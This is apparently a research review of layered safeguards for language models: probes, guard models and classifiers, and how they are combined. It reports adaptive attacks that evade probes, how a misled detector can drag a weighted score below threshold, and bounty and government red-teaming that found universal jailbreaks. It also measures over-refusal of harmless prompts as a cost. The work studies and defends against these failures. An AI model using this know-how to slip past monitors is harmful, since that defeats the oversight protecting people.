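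Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard with an automated adversary that adapted its prompts to that safeguard and tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviours from the model. A language model graded the replies. The table gives the results for Vicuna. The two safeguards that change the answer don't block prompts, so they have no blocking rate.

| Safeguard | Plain harmful prompts blocked | Adversarial prompts blocked | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
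|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model | 98% | 96% | 3% | 26% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 0% | 73% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 75% | 15% |
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 0% | 72% | 8% |
| Odd-text filter | 0% | 0% | 74% | 8% |
| Added instruction | – | – | 75% | 39% |
| Majority of altered copies | – | – | 65% | 20% |

The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts and none of the adversarial ones. The adversarial prompts scored 66 points lower on average than the plain ones, and their highest score was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2. An ordinary test using only plain harmful prompts and harmless ones would not have revealed this failure, since the probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.93. The early-layer probe was better at telling two harmless datasets apart (0.87) than at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.64),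 so it probably detects topic or style more than harm.

### Three questions about joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Can an adversary get the same harmful behaviours past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each?
- Do two safeguards fail on the same prompt? The joint-failure formula from earlier in the report applies only here.
- How much gets past the assembled stack when the adversary attacks all the safeguards at once?

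A behaviour can evade each detector separately without evading both at once. One prompt might get the behaviour past the probe, while a different prompt gets it past the guard model. The guard model may still catch the first prompt and the probe may catch the second, in which case a system with both detectors would block both prompts. The adversary would then need a third prompt that evades both detectors, and testing each detector separately doesn't show whether one exists.

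### The same behaviours

Some correlation between safeguards would appear even if they had nothing in common. To measure this baseline, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times on Vicuna without any safeguard and compared which behaviours succeeded. The three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, averaging 0.62. Only a correlation above this level can be attributed to the safeguards themselves.

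No pair of detectors had a correlation clearly above 0.62. The 15 pairs without the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Five of these were above 0.62, but by at most 0.026, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. The two probes had the highest correlation.

Most of the association came from the behaviours, because some are much easier than others to get out of the model. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour succeeded without a safeguard, the average correlation among these 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. They also fitted a model in which safeguards share nothing except the difficulty of the behaviour:

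$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{safeguard } d \text{ fails on behaviour } i) = \alpha_d + u_i$$

Here $\alpha_d$ reflects how weak the safeguard is and $u_i$ how easy the behaviour is to elicit. This model predicts an average correlation of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. On Llama-2, difficulty explained only 34%, but attacks on the unprotected model succeeded for about 15 behaviours in 100, and the correlations between repeated runs, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, were too unstable for a useful comparison.

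Failures of the guard model and the middle-layer probe had a correlation of 0.063. With failure rates of 3% and 73%, the highest possible correlation is about 0.11, so the low value is not evidence that fusion would help. The figures for the individual runs imply that nine attempts got past the guard model, and that in eight of those cases the same behaviour also got past the probe. If the failures were independent, the expected number would be between six and seven. Nine cases are too few to show whether the two detectors complement each other.

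### The same prompts

For the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 adversarial prompts from one run on Vicuna. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30 and the early-layer probe none. The likelihood filter also blocked none, so its correlation with the early-layer probe was 1. Because neither blocked anything, this correlation doesn't show a meaningful shared blind spot.

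The probe could have helped the guard model only on the 14 prompts that the guard let through. At the probe's overall rate of just under 4%, it would probably have stopped at most one of them.

Blocking many prompts doesn't guarantee a benefit either. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 shared prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway. Outcomes with and without the probe had a correlation of 0.965.

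The guard model's strength also depended on the adversary. A second adversary, which worked differently and tried far fewer prompts, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model, compared with 3% for the first. This second adversary succeeded 21% of the time against the middle-layer probe and 22% against the unprotected model, so the probe did little to stop the adversary that got past the guard more often.

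### The assembled stack

All seven safeguards together let through 2.3% of attacks on Vicuna, too close to the guard model's 3.0% to count as an improvement. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested the other six without the guard model. They predicted that 47% of attacks would succeed, based on the behaviours that got past all six when each was tested separately. In the test, 57% succeeded, which was still better than the 65% for the strongest of the six alone. The two probes together let through 75% of attacks, compared with a predicted 67%. The middle-layer probe alone let through 73%.

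The predictions were also too low for false refusals. For 60% of the harmless prompts, at least one of the seven safeguards refused when tested alone, but the assembled stack refused 83%. The stack refused 23 of the 100 prompts even though no safeguard refused them by itself. On a separate set of harmless prompts that sound sensitive, the stack refused 398 of 400.

The extra refusals came largely from the two safeguards that change how the model answers. A probe and a text classifier that only read the exchange would not interact in this way. The middle-layer probe and the guard model each led to refusals on 26% of the harmless prompts, including the 8% that Vicuna refuses unaided. Refusing whenever either detector flags a prompt would therefore lead to refusals on 26% to 44% of them, depending on how much the detectors' mistakes overlap. This is still far too high for ordinary traffic, but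 these harmless prompts were deliberately similar to the harmful ones.

### Why Anthropic found complementary errors

Anthropic's probe and small classifier agreed less on how to rank attacks than its two text classifiers did, and averaging their scores stopped more attacks. This is compatible with Alotaibi and Ahmed's results, partly because scores carry more information than yes-or-no outcomes. In the earlier two-detector example, each detector needed a threshold of about 0.2 on its own, but their average needed only about −0.6. An attack that scores 0 on both detectors gets past each one separately, so it counts as a joint failure in a study of yes-or-no outcomes, even though the average flags it.

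That kind of gain requires scores fairly close to the threshold. The adversary in the newer study pushed the middle-layer probe's scores far below it, so with averaging, the guard model would have needed a higher score to reach the threshold than it needed alone.

The attacks also differed. Cunningham and colleagues scored a fixed collection of exchanges, so their correlation describes attacks people had already written, whereas an adapting adversary looks for prompts on which a particular detector fails. Kramár and colleagues also report that their improved probes and cascades did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks on Gemini.

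The detectors and models differed too. Anthropic's probe read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model than Vicuna or Llama-2. Anthropic trained it on the same kind of exchanges as the text classifiers and set a threshold for the combined score. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined single-layer probes with a ready-made guard model and set each probe's threshold separately. Two of their detectors may fail together because one is very weak under attack, and their study can't show whether a stronger probe would do the same.

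Anthropic didn't measure how much of its correlations came from some attacks being easier to detect than others. But all its detectors scored the same exchanges, so this should have raised the correlation for both pairs, and the pair with the probe still had the lower one. Even so, a low correlation is weak evidence that combining detectors will work. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested 276 pairs of text monitors and found that agreement between scores barely predicted the gain from combining them. This was because agreement about which attacks are easy and agreement in errors were related to the gain in opposite ways. The drop in successful attacks that Anthropic measured when it averaged the scores is better evidence.

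An operator can reasonably expect averaging the two detectors' scores to help against attacks similar to known ones. There is much less justification for multiplying their miss rates to predict how often a determined attacker will succeed.

### How one misled detector affects the combined score

Anthropic's production system puts a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. Suppose the system flags an exchange when the weighted score is above 0, a threshold chosen here for illustration. The classifier gives a harmful exchange a logit of 1.5, but a disguise has misled the probe into giving it −3:

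$$0.55 \times (-3) + 0.45 \times 1.5 \approx -0.98$$

The system misses an exchange that the classifier alone would have caught. If the classifier outputs 1.5, the combined score is positive only when the probe's logit is above about −1.2. If the probe's logit is −3, the classifier would have to output 3.7 to outweigh it.

The same weights help when the disguise misleads the classifier instead. A probe logit of 3 and a classifier logit of −1.5 give 0.98, so the system catches an exchange that the classifier would have missed. Fixed weights can't distinguish these cases because they depend on each detector's usual reliability, not its reliability on the exchange in question.

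In a cascade, a probe logit of −3 could keep the classifier from running at all.

Changes in harmless traffic can also raise the false-positive rate. Suppose new traffic raises all the probe's logits by 2 in the earlier model of harmless conversations, where the two detectors have a correlation of 0.5. A probe with a threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 1.8% of harmless conversations. The weighted score would flag 0.7%, because it rises by only 55% as much as the probe's logits. Fusion limits the increase here, but the false-positive rate is still seven times the intended one.

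Such differences can occur without an attacker. McKenzie and colleagues found that the calibration of their probes varied between datasets and that the probes mostly underestimated the stakes of a conversation. The same logit can therefore mean different things in medical notes and in chats about mental health, but a fixed weight scales it by the same amount in both.

### Letting one extreme score decide

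One remedy is an override that also flags an exchange when either detector's score is very high, whatever the average. An override at a logit of 1.4 would catch the example above. In the same model of harmless traffic, a threshold of 0 on the weighted score flags about 0.03% of conversations, and the override adds at most 0.02 percentage points. Real detectors may produce far more extreme scores on harmless text than a bell curve predicts. The middle-layer probe's threshold, which Alotaibi and Ahmed set to block 1% of ordinary instructions, blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their main test. An override on such a probe would flag every harmless prompt that the probe scored very high.

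Adding detectors also raises the false-positive rate if any one of them can trigger a flag. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested 23 detectors of AI-written abstracts, each set to flag about 1% of human writing. When a flag from any detector counted, the false-positive rate was 11.9%. New thresholds for the combined group lowered this to 1.1%, but the share of missed abstracts from the AI model that was hardest to detect rose from 1.4% to 16.4%.

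McKenzie and colleagues compared three ways to combine a probe with a text classifier on escalated cases: taking the higher score, averaging the scores, or replacing the probe's score. Averaging the scores of cases near the median worked most consistently. They used balanced data and no adaptive adversary, so the comparison doesn't show whether an override is worth its false positives in live traffic. In a cascade, an override on the classifier's score works only if the classifier runs, so the operator would have to send it some exchanges that the probe scores as safe.

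### Watching for disagreement

A large gap between the scores can mean that something has misled one detector. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) describes a system that averages three text-based scores with fixed weights and sends a prompt to a human reviewer when the scores disagree or the total is near the threshold. This puts the burden on reviewers instead of users, but it can create a lot of extra work. In the model of harmless traffic, about 2.4% of conversations have a gap of at least 4.5 logits, the size of the gap in the example. Reviewing only those where at least one detector also scores above 0 reduces the share reviewed to about 0.07%.

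Some disagreement between the detectors is normal, since a probe may flag a harmful prompt while the classifier rates the model's refusal as safe. A sudden rise in the disagreement rate on ordinary traffic is probably more informative than any single case. Disagreement can't reveal an attack that both detectors miss.

A related method adds a detector of unfamiliar inputs. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested this method on alignment failures in language models, a broader category than harmful requests. It used fixed false-positive rates, which makes it easy to compare results at the same rate of false alarms. The added signals were perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from familiar data.

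| Detector | Failures caught at 0.5% false positives | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| Several guard models | 34.0% | 37.0% | 42.5% |
| Guard and perplexity | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 34.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| All three signals | 35.5% | 44.8% | 50.2% |

Adding a different kind of signal helped more than adding extra guard models. But the benefit was small at the strictest setting, and live systems often need false-positive rates well below 0.5%.

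### Refitting the weights

An operator can also collect labelled examples of the new traffic and refit the weights. Reducing the probe's weight to 0.2 would raise the combined score in the first example from −0.98 to 0.6, so the system would catch that attack. But in the reverse case, with the probe at 3 and the classifier at −1.5, the score would fall from 0.98 to −0.6, and the system would miss the attack. The refit should therefore use a mixture of old and new attacks. The new weights also need a new threshold, which the operator can set to keep the false-positive rate at its old level, though this may mean more misses.

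McKenzie and colleagues improved a probe by retraining it with as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting. They left the fusion weights alone, so this is only indirect evidence that refitting those weights would help. It does suggest retraining a misled detector before reducing its weight in the combined score.

Adjusting the weights automatically, without labels, is riskier. *Majorization-Guided Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models under Modality-Specific Shift* (2026) tested this on models that combine images and text. When the text was corrupted, a simple method that made the model more confident in its predictions lowered accuracy from 58.0% to 55.4%. Such a method can further strengthen a corrupted signal that already dominates. The paper's method, which adjusts the fusion step more carefully, reached 66.5%. When both images and text were corrupted, it raised accuracy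 only from 21.7% to 26.3%.

Training a system to recognise an unreliable signal is also difficult. In *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026), a medical system greatly reduced the weight on corrupted laboratory results, as intended, but failed when heart recordings were severely corrupted. Neither study involved an attacker, who could look for inputs that make a safety monitor give too much weight to the wrong detector. Automatic weights would therefore need their own adversarial tests.

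## Evidence from systems in use and human testing

In January 2026 Anthropic published the design and fusion weights of a system it built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. In this system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, a linear probe reads the model's activations and scores every exchange while the model writes its reply. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange also goes to an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system computes

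$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the final logit is too high, the system refuses. This is the single-threshold cascade described earlier, with weights close to the equal split that worked well in the averaging experiment. Cunningham and colleagues don't explain how they chose 0.55 and 0.45, or which layers the production probe reads. Like the experiment, the deployment doesn't isolate the attention layers.

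### A month of real traffic

Anthropic tried the system on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It calls this a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, so the classifier cleared more than 99% of what it received.

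Anthropic's announcement calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. Some of the 50 flags may have been correct, so the actual false-positive rate could be lower. The month of traffic doesn't provide a miss rate. To estimate one, Anthropic would have had to look for harmful exchanges among the 99.95% that the system passed.

A shadow deployment also can't show how people react to refusals. Users never see one, so they have no reason to reword a request, and attackers learn nothing about the threshold.

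### Costs and refusals in four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system with three earlier ones. The first has separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply, the second has one exchange classifier, and the third is a cascade of two exchange classifiers without a probe. The table gives compute relative to the first system, and its last two columns use data from attacks by humans.

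| System | Model guarded | Compute | Production queries refused | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cascade without a probe | Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Production system | Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

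The compute figures are consistent. The first classifier used 77% of the older cascade's compute, or 21.4 of 27.8 units. Replacing it with a probe, which uses almost no compute, leaves the 6.4 units used by the second stage. The second stage then receives 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10%, which reduces the compute to 3.5 units and matches the published figure.

The compute saving is much better established than any gain in security, because it can be measured by counting operations and doesn't depend on who attacked the system. But the saving comes from using the probe as a filter, so a system that ignored the probe's score after escalation and let the text classifier decide alone would use the same amount of compute.

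The production system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier, but not all of that saving comes from probes. A newer text classifier with more efficient software had already cut that compute by a factor of three. Anthropic estimates that the total overhead would be roughly 1% if the system guarded Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for its first published classifiers. The percentage would be higher on a model that takes less compute to run.

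The production system refused slightly more queries than the cascade without a probe, 0.050% compared with 0.036%. That is 14 more in every 100,000 queries, or an increase of about 40%. This may be because the probe flags more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers do, as it did in the laboratory. The systems also served different models and different users. According to an appendix, the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment, but the main text describes a month for the production system.

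Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% drop in refusals from its original system, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%. The drop is only about a third when compared with a later version of that system, in the first row of the table, which had a rate of 0.073%. Anthropic set the thresholds of the first two systems in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but in production one refused almost twice as many queries as the other, so a rate set on public data is only a rough guide to the rate on live traffic.

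### What the human attackers found

The red-teamers took part in a bounty programme that paid up to $35,000. They tried to find one strategy that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an answer from the model without safeguards, under the same kind of rubric grading as in the averaging experiment. Anthropic calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of the eight questions.

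Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against the production system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, and no attack produced answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. The system's rate of 5.1 vulnerabilities per million attempts was the lowest of the four systems, compared with 8.8 for the cascade without a probe.

A single event is very little to base a rate on. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and standard 95% intervals are easy to calculate:

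| System | Vulnerabilities found | Plausible expected number | Rate per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production system | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.1 to 28 |
| Cascade without a probe | 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 2.9 to 21 |

The first interval contains the second. At the older cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is not surprising.

A direct comparison gives the same answer. The two systems had six vulnerabilities between them, and the production system received 25.8% of the attempts. If the systems were equally vulnerable, the chance that it would account for at most one of the six is

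$$0.742^6 + 6 \times 0.258 \times 0.742^5 \approx 0.51$$

A result this good would happen by chance about half the time. The data are compatible with the production system being 80 times harder to break than the cascade or five times easier.

Even the production system's improvement over the oldest system is uncertain. The oldest system had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. If nothing had changed, the same calculation gives a 15% chance of a result at least as favourable to the production system. The evidence for exchange classifiers as a group is somewhat stronger. The three systems that use them had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, the oldest would account for 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time. This supports reading the prompt and the reply together, as all three newer systems do, but it does not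 support adding a probe.

The absence of a universal jailbreak, one that answers all eight questions, is weak evidence too. Attackers found four against the oldest system. At that rate, they would find none in 198,000 attempts about a third of the time. Participants in the bounty programme also found none against the cascade without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

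These calculations treat attempts as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence. The red-teamers made about 114 attempts per hour, which suggests that many were automated or small variations on one another. The count also leaves out anyone whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. A stricter system would refuse more queries and so bring more people into the count, which would lower its measured rate even if it stopped no more attacks.

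Anthropic also points out that the one vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But the minimum tends to fall as the number of finds rises. The five vulnerabilities in the older cascade took 33 hours to find on average. If search times were exponentially distributed with that mean, the fastest of five finds would take less than seven hours on average, while a single find would take 33. So 30 hours is about what one would expect if the production system were no harder to break than the older cascade.

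### Why fusion can't take the credit

A much larger trial would narrow the intervals, but it wouldn't separate the effect of fusion from the other changes. The production system guarded Sonnet 4.5, and the older cascade guarded Opus 4. The probe replaced a small text classifier in the first stage and also contributed to the final score, so either role could explain a gain. The production system also refused more queries, and a stricter threshold alone would probably stop more attacks.

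Anthropic changed the terms of testing between the second and third systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants the old questions with their scoring guides, and increased the rewards for attacks that worked on many questions. It tested the last two systems under these revised terms, but the red-teamers may have gained experience between the two campaigns.

When comparing the first two systems, Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of guarded model probably matters little, because earlier work found that the system's robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. This argument is weaker for a system with a probe, because the probe reads the guarded model's activations.

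A cleaner trial would compare two versions of the production system on the same model, one that averages the scores after escalation and one that uses only the text classifier's score. Anthropic would set both to the same refusal rate and assign red-teamers to them at random. Each version would need about five million attempts, roughly 26 times as many as the production system received, to detect a halving of the older cascade's rate with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. Scoring recorded attacks takes far fewer resources, so the static averaging experiment remains the better evidence for fusion, despite its limits.

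### Google's probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has also put internal detectors into use. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. They worked with the Google product team that added the probes.

Kramár and colleagues report no measurements from that deployment. They don't state how much traffic the live probes flag, what the thresholds are, or what happens after a flag. They also don't say whether the live system passes uncertain cases to a second model, as their experimental cascade did, so the paper is not evidence that Google combines two detectors in production. They list probes on the model's output as future work.

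The deployment shows that Google considered probes accurate and computationally efficient enough for a major product. It adds nothing to the laboratory evidence on how many attacks they stop.

### Claude and GPT safeguards in late 2026

Anthropic still used a probe and a text classifier together in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how the company blocks harmful cyber use of Fable, the version for the general public. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and escalates anything it classifies as related to cybersecurity. A trained language model then decides whether to block the conversation "in combination with the initial probe's verdict". Anthropic says it modelled this approach on its constitutional classifiers. The card gives no weights or formula, so readers can't tell whether the system still averages logits.

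Two differences from the Sonnet 4.5 system affect where the threshold should be set. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused, so a false positive disrupts the user less. Anthropic also chose a wide safety margin because of Fable 5.1's cyber abilities, and expects more false positives than with Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards caught essentially all the harmful examples in its main coverage test. For a separate test on finding software vulnerabilities, Anthropic used a language model to label examples from traffic that its monitoring probes had selected. Such a test can reveal false positives, but it is likely to understate misses because it excludes conversations the probes overlooked.

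OpenAI began using internal detectors in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces "activation classifiers" for two of the family's three models, Sol and Terra, but not for the cheapest, Luna. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply and runs a separate check for harmful content, then either resumes the reply or stops it. OpenAI doesn't disclose which activations the classifiers read. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, describes the same arrangement for the newer model.

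OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to help decide which conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity get a closer look. They run alongside older topic classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to a larger model that reasons about OpenAI's safety rules and can block the reply. If one classifier misses harmful content, another can still escalate it, whereas in Anthropic's cascade, content that the probe clears never reaches the text classifier. OpenAI does not describe combining the scores into one, and the larger model's verdict appears to replace them.

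OpenAI tested the complete monitoring system for GPT-5.6 on deliberately difficult examples:

| Subject | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the reply | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The published results include no false-positive rate and no comparison with a version without activation classifiers, so they don't show how much the internal signal adds. They do suggest that checks on the prompt and on the reply tend to miss the same examples. If "overall" means that at least one of the two checks caught the example, the joint-failure formula from earlier gives a correlation between their misses of about 0.39 in biology and 0.82 in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the reply caught less than one additional example in a hundred.

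For biology, OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers. It says it does this to make the safeguards' failures less correlated, but it doesn't report whether this worked.

### Outside tests of OpenAI's safeguards

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every one, often within hours. Its testers had help that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to block each reported attack, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. These times aren't comparable with the 30 hours in Anthropic's programme, because the subject, the access and the definition of success all differed. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude too much from one bounty programme that produced no universal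 jailbreak.

OpenAI's automated search for attacks used more than 700,000 GPU hours. The best attack it found completed 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with blocking turned off, and 10.0% with the safeguards on. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards against that attack, it completed none. The drop from 83.0% to 10.0% measures the combined effect of all the safeguards on one attack, while the later drop to zero shows only that OpenAI fixed a known weakness.

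Four private companies later tested GPT-6 Astra with similar feedback and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This result can't be attributed to the activation classifiers, because the model itself had changed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio measured both kinds of error in the safeguarded model. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted it to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests answered fell from 99% to 95.3%. These figures, too, combine the model's own refusals with blocks by the monitoring system.

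### When the guarded model changes

OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each new model. The smaller models don't always have them. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Luna the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no activation classifiers.

When the monitored model changes, a combined system may need a new probe but not a different model for its text classifier. The probe in Anthropic's averaging experiment read activations from Claude Sonnet 4, so the production system needed a new one for Sonnet 4.5. The text classifier could again be based on Haiku 4.5.

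Training a new probe is fairly easy. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of the exchanges in their training dataset and found that using more didn't help. They recommend recomputing activations during training instead of storing them, because activations take up so much data that moving them takes longer than recomputing them. Several versions of a probe can then train on the same activations at once.

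The fusion step also needs checking. If a new probe ranks exchanges exactly as the old one did but its logits are twice as large, the old weights raise its influence from 55% of the total to 71%. The escalation and final thresholds are then both wrong. Recalibrating the new probe's logits would fix the problem in this example, but a probe that misses different exchanges might need different weights. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes how it checks thresholds or weights after a change of model.

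During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that software faults could let attacks through as effectively as a weakness in a classifier. They recommend testing the whole system end to end. These tests are needed more often when every model requires a new probe.
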